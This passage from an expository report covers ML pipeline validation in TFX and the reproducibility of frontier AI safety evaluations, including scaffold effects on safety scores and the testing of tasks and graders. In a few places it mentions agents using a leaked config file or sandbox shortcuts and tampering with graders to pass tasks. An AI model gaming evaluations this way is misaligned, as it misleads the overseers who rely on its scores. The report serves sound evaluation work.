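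A new model that scores 0.80 is well above the minimum but worse than the current one. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* gives an example rule that a new model's AUC must not be lower than the baseline's. Under that rule, Evaluator withholds its "blessing", a yes-or-no record attached to the model. Pusher, the component that deploys models, checks this record and does not deploy the model if it is no.

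The fixed minimum catches slow decline, while the comparison with the previous version catches sudden drops. Day-to-day noise makes a strict "not lower" rule impractical for many teams, so suppose the store tolerates a drop of 0.005 from one version to the next. Twelve such drops in a row would each pass, yet together they would take the model from 0.81 to 0.75. The fixed minimum would stop the thirteenth. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist by Google engineers, recommends combining loose fixed limits with tighter comparisons with the previous version. It also advises teams to apply limits to separate slices of the data, because overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by half.

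A good model may still fail to run. Engineers update training code more often than they update the servers that run the finished models, so an older server may be unable to load a model that uses a newer operation. InfraValidator tests the model on the serving software before release. TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component* describes this check as optional but recommended. Many teams add a canary release, in which the new model first handles a small share of real traffic.

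When a model fails validation, the team gets an alert and the previous model stays in service. Rejecting a model therefore causes little disruption, which is a large part of why an automatic validation gate was acceptable, but a store whose checks are too strict will keep serving an ageing model. Gates for frontier models raise other problems, since rejecting a model can delay a major product launch.

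Choosing the limits is difficult because a continuously retrained model is supposed to change. Users tire of the alerts if the limits are too tight, but loose limits can miss real faults. Baylor and colleagues found that most bugs changed model quality so dramatically that loose limits caught them. They cautioned that this impression suffers from strong selection bias, since they may have missed subtler bugs.

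### Training-serving skew

A model can pass every check on recorded data and still do badly in use because live data reaches it in a different form. Google's engineers call this training-serving skew. It often arises because separate code calculates the same input for training and for live use. The training code may be flexible and slow, so that researchers can experiment, while the live code has to run in milliseconds. If the two round numbers or handle missing values differently, the live inputs will differ from those the model was trained on.

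The Google Play app store was one of the first users of TFX. Its engineers found this kind of skew when they compared the training data with the same day's live logs. A few fields were always present in training but always missing from the logs. The engineers then ran a live experiment in which some users got the corrected system. Removing the skew increased the app install rate on the store's main page by 2%.

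This live experiment is the best evidence in the TFX literature that a pipeline check improved a product, because it separates the effect of the correction from the effects of other changes. But it shows only the value of finding this one fault, in a case that the platform's developers selected and reported, so we can't use it to estimate how often TFX finds such faults.

TFX removes one source of skew by packaging the calculations from Transform with the finished model, so that training and live use share them. To detect other skew, Breck and colleagues advise teams to save a sample of live requests, each with an identifier, and later check that the training code gives exactly the same values for them as the live system did. They call this perhaps the most important test on their list and the one that teams implemented least.

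### Artifacts, lineage and weak contracts

Drawing on this experience, Katsiapis and colleagues compare training to compiling, because a compiler turns code into a program and training turns code and data into a model. On this view, data needs the same care as code, so a team should keep versions of its data, test it and track its errors as bugs. The TFX team accordingly treats artifacts, meaning everything a pipeline consumes or produces and keeps, as no less important than the programs that process them. These artifacts include the summary statistics, the schema and even the blessing.

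Lineage is the record of which artifacts and versions produced a given artifact. The paper compares it to a stack trace, the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes, which a programmer reads backwards to find the cause. A model rarely crashes. It becomes less accurate instead, perhaps because of something that happened weeks earlier in another team's logging code, and lineage lets an engineer trace the problem back to that source. An engineer can also follow lineage forwards. If the store had accepted its day of data recorded in milliseconds, that day would have stayed in the ten-day window for ten successive daily models, and the lineage record would list all ten, along with any other systems that had used them.

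TFX keeps this record automatically in a component called ML Metadata, which stores each run of each pipeline component with links to its inputs and outputs. These links form a graph. A busy pipeline's graph can be large, with up to 6,953 nodes in Google's records, so engineers need software to search it.

Knowing exactly what went into a model does not guarantee that anyone can make it again. Breck and colleagues note that training twice on the same data often gives different models, because training involves random choices and because several processors may handle the data in an unpredictable order. Setting the random numbers in advance helps but does not always solve the problem. (Lineage for safety evaluations, which have further sources of variation, comes up in the next section.)

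The authors' idea of a weak contract explains why this checking cannot give the assurance that software tests give. A contract is an expectation that a piece of software must meet. A function that sorts a list has a strong contract, since every list has a definite right answer and a single wrong one proves a fault. A model has a weak contract, which might be that it classifies at least 90% of a set of 10,000 labelled photographs correctly. One wrong answer does not break that contract, so an engineer can check it only in aggregate, over many cases.

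With 10,000 photographs, the random error in that 90% is only about 0.6 percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether the photographs resemble those that users will send. A programmer can feed a function millions of random inputs and get good evidence about cases nobody thought of, but Katsiapis and colleagues say that for models, realistic examples that differ from the training data are "notoriously difficult to produce". TFX makes sure that somebody has stated the contract and that the pipeline checks it every time, but it doesn't make the contract stronger.

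### Did teams use the checks?

When Baylor and colleagues built the part of TFX that validates models, no product team had asked for it, and few switched it on after hearing what it did. It clearly required more settings and more computing, and it could leave a team stuck with an old model. Teams became eager to use it after a failure in production that validation would have prevented. The developers concluded that validation should be on by default and need no configuration.

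Breck and colleagues tried to create the incentive without the failure. Their checklist has 28 tests in four groups of seven. A team gets half a point for a test that it runs by hand and documents, and a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. Here is how that works for an invented team:

| Group | One of its seven tests | Team's points |
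|---|---|---|
| Data | All code that creates input features has tests | 5 |
| Model | Quality is sufficient on all important slices of data | 4 |
| Infrastructure | Operators can quickly restore an earlier model | 6 |
| Monitoring | Training and live use compute the same feature values | 1 |

The average is 4, which would count as strong, but the team's score is the minimum, 1, which on the checklist means possible serious holes in reliability. Taking the minimum stops a team from making up for poor monitoring in production with more tests of its code, although the authors worried that individuals might get discouraged when their work didn't change the score.

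"The ML Test Score" draws on interviews with 36 Google teams. At least half of the teams scored above zero on most of the tests, but no test was used by more than 80% of them. One team discovered that the code creating its model's inputs was a thousand-line file with no tests. Another realised that it couldn't detect poor performance in a single country where its worldwide service ran. Several teams assumed that a larger team upstream or downstream would catch any problem. A speech team had concluded that its system could not be biased because it handled only waveforms, until the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

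So the checklist found gaps that competent engineers had overlooked. The authors calibrated the scale against their impressions of Google's own systems and did not compare scores with later incidents, so the paper does not show whether a higher score leads to fewer failures. They also calculated that a hypothetical system with TFX's standard settings would count as "reasonably tested", but had not yet measured real TFX systems.

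The best quantitative evidence came four years later, in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021). The paper analysed the lineage records of 3,000 TFX pipelines at Google, which had trained over 450,000 models in about four months. The study would have been impossible if TFX had not recorded lineage automatically. Only a few teams had accepted validation at first, but by the time of the study about half of the pipelines used the components that validate data and models. Many production systems still did not use these checks, even though the platform offered them ready-made.

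Analysing and validating data and models took about 35% of all computing, while training took less than a third and importing data took 22%. On these figures, a computing budget that treats the checks as a small addition to training would be far too low.

Around 80% of the trained models never reached users, though the paper's introduction puts the figure at three in four. A model might fail a validation check, be no better than its predecessor, or arrive when the system was limiting how often it accepted new ones, so the study doesn't show that the validation gate stopped these models. Xin and colleagues looked for a simple cause and found none. For example, the training code was unchanged from the previous run for about 84% of the deployed models and 85% of the others, so new bugs in that code were not the main explanation. The study also left out pipelines that had never deployed a model,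 so the share of unused models across all of Google's pipelines was probably higher.

The researchers saw the unused models mainly as a waste of computing. They trained a model to predict which runs would produce unused models, and estimated that it could cut this waste in half without delaying any model that would have gone into use.

### What the platform cost

Katsiapis and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of a shared platform. TFX relies on other open-source software, and the effort of managing those dependencies grows faster than their number. The effort of supporting different kinds of computer and device also grows faster than the number supported. Offering the platform in layers, from small libraries to complete services, adds work roughly in proportion to the number of layers and leaves some users unsure which to choose. Flexibility also makes the system harder to build correctly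 and to support.

Compatibility with other systems is the worst of these, because the options multiply. If users can choose among three schedulers, three data-processing engines, three databases and three kinds of hardware, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The team tested some combinations thoroughly but said it lacked the expertise and resources to test them all.

TFX's recent history shows those drawbacks. The package index PyPI still distributes the public version in 2026, but TensorFlow's *TFX 1.21.0 Release* lists nothing new for people who build pipelines. Most of the changes keep TFX working with newer versions of Python, TensorFlow and various build tools, and the developers dropped four add-on packages because they were outdated or incompatible. Google's developer forum has only a handful of questions about TFX from 2025 and 2026. The public project appears to be in maintenance, although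 this is weak evidence of how much Google still uses TFX internally.

The approach has spread further than the software. Xin and colleagues point out that by 2021, platforms from Microsoft and others offered much the same steps, including data and model validation, and several kept similar records of what they had run.

### The conditions at Google

Some of this success came from Google's circumstances. Google controlled the data, the training code, the servers and the products, so a central team could build a check once and give it to hundreds of other teams. In the interviews by Breck and colleagues, for example, the teams that used canary releases usually did so because their existing release software made it easy. A team without such software had tried a canary release once and found it so painful that it vowed never to do another.

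Google's teams also retrained their models often. In the 2021 study, pipelines trained an average of 150 models each over four months, so the work of setting up a check was spread over many uses. Teams nearly always had a previous model as a baseline, and if a model failed the checks, they would soon have another.

The methods also benefited from quick feedback. An advertising system can compare its predictions with actual clicks almost immediately. Even inside Google, teams had difficulty applying the methods where feedback was scarce. Some of the teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed had no correct answers to test against, or could get them only at great expense. Those teams struggled to measure how quickly their models went out of date and to check a model's quality before putting it into service.

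Google Play's goal was to get people to install apps, and it could count installs. AUC is only a stand-in for that goal, so Breck and colleagues advise teams to test the stand-in by giving a small group of users a deliberately worsened model and checking whether live results fall as predicted from the recorded data. A store can run this test because the worst outcome is that some people see unhelpful suggestions for a few days. An evaluator cannot run a similar experiment to find out whether a score on practice networks predicts real break-ins.

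## Can a frontier safety evaluation be reproduced?

Evaluators who can't compare their scores with real break-ins can still have someone else repeat the work and see whether the result is the same, though this is a weaker check. A result can be "the same" in several senses, some much more useful than others.

In the invented test of twelve practice networks, a second team might successfully run the developer's code and tasks on its own computers. That would show only that the developer's package included everything essential. If the second team also gets a similar score, the first score is less likely to be a fluke. But both teams would have reported about 25% if neither had noticed the backup file that gave away the secret string. A third team could build its own networks, write its own harness and test again whether the model can break into a small company. Reaching the same conclusion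 this way would be much better evidence, because two separately built tests are unlikely to contain the same leftover file.

Managers deciding on a release need a repeated evaluation to lead to the same conclusion, and similar scores don't guarantee that. With a 20% threshold, scores of 19% and 21% lead to opposite decisions, while scores of 12% and 18%, though further apart, lead to the same one.

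### What the record has to hold

Anyone repeating an evaluation has to know what the first team did. A lineage record for this purpose must describe the whole test as well as the model, so it has to cover more than TFX's records did. Most of the items below come from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes, wrote for outside evaluators.

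| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, and the company whose servers ran it | A rerun tests a different model, or a degraded copy |
| Exact prompts | A small change in wording shifts the score |
| Tools and sandbox contents | The model has more or less to work with |
| Harness version | Nobody knows which code ran |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | The model answers more randomly, or thinks for less time |
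| Limits on tokens, time and attempts | A model that ran out of budget looks incapable |
| Whether safeguards were on | Refusals look like inability |
| Grader version and instructions | The same answer gets a different mark |
| Full transcripts of runs and of grading | Nobody can look for cheating or grading errors |
| Purpose of each run | Practice runs end up in the final score |

Under the guidance, evaluators should also record the settings they tried and rejected. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a score came from the first attempt or was the best of fifty.

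These details are easy to record wrongly or lose. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports an experiment on how test conditions change safety scores. About 2,000 answers that should have come from Google's Gemini 3 Pro had come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 66 answers from another model were stored with the wrong question. The records were good enough to reveal these errors, so Gringras could exclude the affected answers. A second model had also checked a sample of the grades, but the files did not link each check to the request that produced it. For 905 rows, more than one request fits, and nobody can now establish which is correct.

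Even a complete record may not be enough to rerun the experiment. Two of its model names, "deepseek-chat" and "mistral-large-latest", are labels that a provider can reassign to a newer model. The same code may then test a different model a year later, and outsiders can't run the old version unless the provider keeps it available.

### Why the same test gives different scores

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then picks one at random. Evaluators can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token, although some models don't offer this setting. Answers still vary, partly because providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic,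 (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference that small can change which one the model picks. This rarely matters for a one-word answer, but an agent that chooses a different command at its third step may spend the next two hours attacking a different machine.

Providers also differ in how they run a model. Some store its numbers at lower precision to save memory (quantisation) or limit it to reading less text at once. Bugs in the serving software can make a model perform worse without any error message. The International Network advises evaluators to try a few questions first and investigate if the scores are far from published ones.

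A time limit makes an agent's score depend partly on server speed. An agent with an hour per task can write 180,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second, but only 90,000 if a busy server halves that speed. A token limit avoids this problem, though it can be too low. Gringras had planned to allow answers of up to 2,048 tokens when the model worked through a more complex harness, but a configuration error set the limit at 1,024. Of the 625 empty answers in the data, 519 had reached the output limit.

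A different harness can change a model's behaviour far more than any of this. A later section describes a case OpenAI found in which its production harness changed a model's behaviour more than a hundredfold.

The grader also adds variation. In a side experiment, Gringras used a short program to find the letter of the model's chosen answer. When a model began "I can determine that...", the program recorded the pronoun "I" as the answer. Some harnesses encouraged longer replies than others, so the error affected them unequally. Correcting it reduced the gap between two harnesses from 48 points to 15. An earlier version of the study had identified refusals by keywords. When Gringras regraded the answers with a language model, he found that four of five exploratory findings had been wrong or overstated. One apparent fall of 14.2 points became a rise of 3.6 points.

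Finally, two teams can run identical tests and summarise the results differently. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each try and gets five tries, its average success rate is 20%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and its chance of succeeding in a majority of tries is about 6%. All three are legitimate measures, but a reader who doesn't know which one a report used can't compare its results with those of other reports.

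### How large the error bars should be

Some disagreement between two runs is due to chance, and evaluators can estimate how much. Suppose a model passes half of 100 independent tasks. A single pass-or-fail result with even odds has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The standard error of the score, the typical size of its chance error, is therefore √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 40% to 60%.

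Now suppose that the 100 tasks are really 20 families of five, and that the tasks in a family all depend on the same kind of security flaw. A model that knows the flaw will tend to pass all five. Let the correlation between two tasks in a family be 0.5. The variance of the number of passes in one family is then:

5 × 0.25 + (5 × 4) × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.25 + 2.5 = 3.75

With independent tasks it would be only 1.25. The variance of the whole score is also three times as large, so the standard error grows by √3, from 5 points to about 8.7, and the 95% interval runs from 33% to 67%. The 100 tasks give about as much information as 33 independent ones.

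Rerunning the same tasks reduces only some of this uncertainty, because a perfectly repeatable score can still be a poor estimate of a model's ability. A model that always passes 50 of 100 independent tasks and always fails the rest will score exactly 50% on every run. Its score on a fresh sample of 100 tasks from the same source would still have a standard error of 5 points, because the new sample might include more or fewer of the tasks that the model can do.

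To claim that two scores agree, a team should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Overlapping intervals aren't enough, because very wide intervals nearly always overlap. Gringras chose a margin of 2 percentage points and required the 90% interval for the difference to fall within it. With two separate samples of independent tasks and pass rates near 50%, this would take about 3,400 tasks in each sample, even if the two scores were identical. Using the same tasks for both runs can reduce that number considerably, but few evaluators could run anywhere near 3,400 tasks when each takes a model hours.

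There are better methods than these simple formulas. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3 recommends a type of regression called a generalised linear mixed model, which can account for some questions being harder than others. NIST tried it on 22 AI models and three common benchmarks and says it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

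### What happens when the scaffold changes

Gringras's main experiment concerned variation due to what Gringras calls a scaffold, a program around the model that splits up tasks, offers tools or gets a second opinion. Error bars don't cover this variation. Most published scores on bias or truthfulness come from putting a question directly to a model, but in use the model often runs inside a scaffold. The scaffold is part of what evaluators call the harness.

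The experiment used six models available in February 2026 and 2,617 test items. There were 800 questions on social bias, 817 on common misconceptions, and 500 that tempt a model to agree with a user's stated opinion (sycophancy). The other 500 were harmful and harmless requests, to see whether the model refused the right ones. Each model was to answer every item in four ways:

- directly, with no scaffold;
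- through ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, may use a simple tool, and continues;
- with a critic, a second copy of the model that reviews the answer before the first copy revises it;
- through map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers.

That makes 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data.

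Direct questioning produced safe answers 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, which was within the 2-point margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

Much of that fall may come from how the scaffold handles multiple-choice questions. When map-reduce splits a question into separate prompts, it usually drops the answer options, which appeared in at most 4% of the split prompts that Gringras traced. On a sample of 200 questions, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of five models, but none of it for Llama 4. A company that deployed a model this way would still get the worse answers, but they would not show that the model had become less safe in general.

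The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%, about 33 times as much. It would be easy to read this as evidence that scaffolds hardly matter. The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, however, so they were bound to explain a lot: models gave the safe answer to 91% of the bias questions and 34% of the sycophancy questions. The average effect of a scaffold also hides large effects in opposite directions. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, yet it changed the order of the models:

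| Model | Resisted sycophancy, asked directly | Resisted sycophancy, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% (1st) | 32.2% (3rd) |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% (2nd) | 45.8% (1st) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% (3rd) | 30.4% (4th) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% (4th) | 33.4% (2nd) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% (5th) | 29.8% (5th) |

Each score is based on about 500 questions, so the small gaps between the lower-ranked models in the map-reduce column could be due to chance. The reversal between Opus and GPT-5.2 is much too large to be due to chance.

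A smaller experiment compared the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 led Opus 57% to 42% with multiple choice but trailed it 60% to 75% with open answers. This evidence is weaker because a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open ones, so the format and the grader changed together. Opus had also led GPT-5.2 on multiple choice in the main experiment, which suggests that the ranking depends partly on which questions an evaluator picks.

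Gringras also tested whether a single overall safety score ranks models consistently when the benchmarks and scaffolds change. The estimated reliability was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Only five models had complete data, so the experiment can't show whether an overall score is useless or very good. This uncertainty is reason enough not to base a release decision on such a score.

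None of the benchmarks tests a dangerous ability, which is the main limitation for frontier safety. Scores for hacking or weapons knowledge may be more or less sensitive to the scaffold than scores for bias. The scaffolds were also simple. ReAct had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, and the model used a tool in about a quarter of the recorded runs. Gringras also built the testing software largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but the software might still favour Opus in less visible ways. Gringras has published the code and calls for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different model.

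### A rule for published safety claims

Outsiders usually can't repeat a developer's safety evaluation because developers rarely publish enough of it. In May 2026, four Oxford computer scientists proposed a remedy in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, already has a reproducibility checklist that other conferences have copied.

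One paper describes an "evidential inversion" in which frontier safety researchers often disclose less when a claim matters more, the opposite of what happens in most of machine learning. Twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. That year the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers disclose, gave them an average of 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had been trained on the questions.

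The paper also presents Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as an example of the most cooperative disclosure available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK institute tested the model independently. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims.

This is good evidence that developers withhold material, but it doesn't show how many of their findings would fail to replicate. The index also covers much more than safety testing, so a low score is weak evidence about any particular evaluation.

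Under the proposal, authors would list each safety claim in a paper and state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions, and with what uncertainty. A paper would count as making such a claim if it argued, for example, that a frontier model is below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. A bare benchmark score would not count. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers:

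| Tier | What the authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, grading rules and model version, so that anyone can rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | The same kind of material, but only with a confidential panel or approved auditors; a summary for everyone else | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background only, and no claim that a model is below a threshold |

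The source gives an invented paper as an example. The invented paper's result on a public set of prompts belongs in the public tier. Its claim that the model stays below a threshold for help with weapons rests on 2,400 secret prompts, so a panel would have to examine them. It also reports 90 days of use without a worsening pattern of incidents, but outsiders can't check this, so the paper could mention it only as context.

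NeurIPS would start with the list of claims, try confidential review on at most five papers in the second year, and add public labels and penalties in the third. The labels would follow the example of the ACM, the computing society, which has separate badges for material that is available, material that reviewers have examined, and results that someone has validated.

One objection is that AI companies don't need a conference's approval. The paper argues in response that companies submit their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of new methods, but the claim that a new model is safe to release usually appears in the company's own report, which no conference reviews. The proposal would raise the standard of the research those reports cite, but not of the reports themselves.

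### Reasons for secrecy, and controlled access

Developers have some good reasons to withhold material. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may itself contain useful instructions. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Publishing a test therefore makes it easier to rerun but less informative about each new model. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they train their models or get the best performance out of them. That is a fair reason to keep material from competitors, but it is the weakest reason to keep it from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

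Controlled access addresses much of this. Medical ethics boards already review patients' data without publishing it, and software companies show security flaws to specialist teams before announcing them. Under the Oxford proposal, national AI institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and secure academic laboratories could host the reviews. The panel would consist of five to seven unaffiliated academics and institute staff, who could not review anyone they had worked with in the previous five years.

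Finding such people may be difficult, since by the paper's own account the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies under review. A limit of five papers a year is also far below the number of safety claims companies make. A panel that reads the prompts and grading rules can judge whether a test was sensible, but it would have to run the test to find out whether the score can be reproduced.

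In another form of controlled access, the evaluator keeps the test secret and runs it on the model. NIST began a programme like this in summer 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers volunteer a model, and NIST tests it on data they haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST will accept only a few outside models at first and has warned against reading too much into the early results. Secret data protects a test from contamination and gives every model the same questions, but it doesn't help anyone check the evaluations developers have run themselves.

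### Shared tools and unfinished guidance

Some obstacles to reproduction come only from incompatible software, and good tools already exist for these. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, sends tasks to models, handles errors and logs the results. It comes with many public benchmarks and lets a team replace one part, such as the grader, while keeping the rest. Singapore's Moonshot does a similar job. The institute has also released an engineering playbook for evaluators, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026).

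A shared tool removes accidental differences between teams, but it can make them repeat the same mistake. If everyone uses the same default harness and it suits a model badly, their scores will agree but all be too low. The International Network therefore recommends grading every model the same way but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to measure the most each model can do.

A team that tunes its prompts on the test questions will overestimate the model. The guidance suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, though it notes that the right split depends on the size of the set. A team that started with 100 independent tasks and kept 25 for the final score would have a standard error of 10 points at a 50% pass rate. When evaluators have few tasks, keeping more of them for the final score makes it more precise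 but leaves fewer for tuning.

The main American guidance is NIST's AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft is voluntary guidance on how to choose a benchmark for a stated purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the International Network was still citing the initial draft in July.

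Both documents deal mainly with the simplest kind of evaluation, in which a model answers set questions and a computer grades the answers. The network's guidance leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful (known as uplift), which together make up a large part of frontier safety evaluation. For agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR. NIST has since turned to uplift. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

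## How can the tasks and graders of an evaluation be tested?

The guidance from NIST and the International Network covers how to run a benchmark, but even a well-run benchmark gives wrong results if its tasks or graders are faulty. A task is much like a small piece of software. The prompt is its specification, the sandbox is the machine it runs on, and the grader is its test. An evaluator can therefore look for bugs in a task before any model attempts it.

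The danger a fault poses depends partly on whether it raises or lowers the score. If a task is impossible or the grader rejects correct work, a model looks less capable than it is. In a test for a dangerous ability, this could lead a company to release a dangerous model. Shortcuts, leaked answers and lenient graders make a model look more capable than it is, so the company may add safeguards it doesn't need. In tests of good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, a grader that is too lenient is more dangerous than one that is too strict.

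### Six faults and how to look for them

Much of the testing of tasks and graders relies on two kinds of submission. A reference solution is a worked answer that should earn full marks, and a known-bad submission is a wrong answer that should fail.

| Fault | Technique that could catch it | What the technique can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No possible solution, perhaps because a file is missing | Run a reference solution in the same sandbox | The reference may use something the model won't have, such as internet access |
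| Wrong answer key | Ask a second person to solve the task independently | Both people may make the same mistake |
| Ambiguous prompt | Code review by someone who hasn't seen the solution | Experts in one field share assumptions they don't notice |
| Shortcut in the sandbox or harness | Known-bad submissions that do no work, copy stray files or tamper with the grader | Shortcuts that nobody thought to try |
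| Answer leaked online or in training data | Search for the task online, and ask models to recite its details | A model may use an answer that it doesn't recite |
| Grader that rewards the wrong thing | Known-bad submissions and unusual but correct ones, kept as regression tests | Wrong answers unlike any in the collection |

Most of these techniques are ordinary software practice. The nearest precedent for handling leaked answers is Hoare's advice to choose some tests at the last minute.

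### One small task

Suppose the team with the twelve practice networks adds a smaller task. The sandbox contains a file of 40 user accounts with scrambled passwords and a list of 1,000 common passwords. The team prompts the model to find every account whose password is on the list and write the account names to a file. There are five such accounts, and the grader passes any file that contains all five names.

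The task's author runs the reference solution, a script that scrambles each common password and looks for matches. It crashes because the sandbox lacks the scrambling program. After the author installs it, the script finds five accounts, but one isn't in the answer key because someone changed a password after the author wrote the key. If the author had produced the key by running the script, the key would have matched the script's output even if the script had a bug. A colleague then writes a separate solution from the prompt alone. She reports only four accounts because she assumed that a disabled one didn't count. The author adds "including disabled accounts" to the prompt.

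Next the author tries some other submissions. A file that lists all 40 accounts passes, because the grader only looks for the five correct names. The author then makes the grader require a file identical to the key, which creates a new fault, since the right names in a different order now fail. A third version compares the names and ignores their order:

| Submission | Should | Version 1: five names present | Version 2: identical to key | Version 3: same names, any order |
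|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Right names, different order | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Empty file | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Four of the five names | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| All 40 names | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |

The author keeps the five submissions and reruns them after every change to the task. To test the submissions themselves, the author deletes the grader's rule against extra names. The file with all 40 names now passes, so rerunning the submissions would detect the loss of that rule. Programmers call this mutation testing. If no verdict had changed, the author would have needed another submission.

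None of these checks would reveal an old setup script in the sandbox that contains the five passwords in plain text. The author would have to search the sandbox or read the transcript of a capable model's attempt at the task. CAISI, the American government's testing center (called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025), found a similar problem in its own evaluations. Agents had found the solution to a task from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left accessible to them.

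Some benchmark builders now run such checks automatically. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned recordings of programmers' command-line sessions into tasks. It admitted a task only if the reference solution passed every test, doing nothing failed every test, and each incomplete solution failed at least one. An AI agent repaired the tests when it could. Only 1,530 of the 5,035 tasks with working sandboxes were admitted.

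### Finding bad questions from the scores

Checking every question by hand is slow, and some benchmarks contain thousands. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used models' past answers to decide which questions experts should look at.

The Stanford team started from the common practice of reporting a benchmark result as a single average. If that average captures everything the benchmark can reveal about a model's ability, the chance of a correct answer has to follow a formula called the Rasch model:

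P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. Since the chance always rises with ability, models that get one question right should also do better on every other question than models that get it wrong.

Suppose 80 models answer two questions, and 40 get question A right. Only 4 of those 40 (10%) get question B right, compared with 12 of the other 40 (30%). One likely explanation is that B has a wrong answer key, so the better models lose the mark for giving the true answer, while weaker ones sometimes happen to give the answer in the key. The researchers measured such patterns with the tetrachoric correlation, which uses right-or-wrong results to estimate how strongly the underlying abilities are correlated.

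The method flagged 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks, and people with relevant knowledge reviewed them. For example, two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, and a native speaker reviewed the Thai ones. In the benchmark where the method was most precise, the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 questions (84%). This figure does not measure how many faulty questions the method missed.

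Stanford HAI's news article *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) says that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid. The paper it covers gives a narrower figure, taken from earlier research, of about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The rate depends on what counts as a fault. The team used annotations that marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions (nearly 9%) as invalid because they were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. When the team also counted grading faults, about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, over nine-tenths of them because of grading. One grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such faults can change rankings. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers revised GSM8K.

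The researchers also tested AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. One of its prompts used the slang word "bird" for a woman and asked for a story built on a harmful stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better than models that understood it.

The statistical method is an easy way to choose questions for review, but it can miss flaws that matter for safety evaluation. If the most capable models are also the best at finding a shortcut in a question, their success will fit the expected pattern and the method will not flag the question. The method may also wrongly flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill. Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models, which few evaluators could collect for a private test that takes hours to run.

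### Audits of agent benchmarks

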